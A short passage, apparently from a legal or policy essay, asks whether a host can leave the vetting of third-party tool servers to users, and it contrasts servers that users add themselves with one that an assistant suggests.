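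Leaving the vetting to users is easiest to justify when a user added a custom server herself after a clear warning. It is much harder to justify when the assistant suggested HotelFinder, because the user did not choose the company and had no practical way to investigate it. No court appears to have decided whether a host could enforce a contract term that leaves the vetting to that user.
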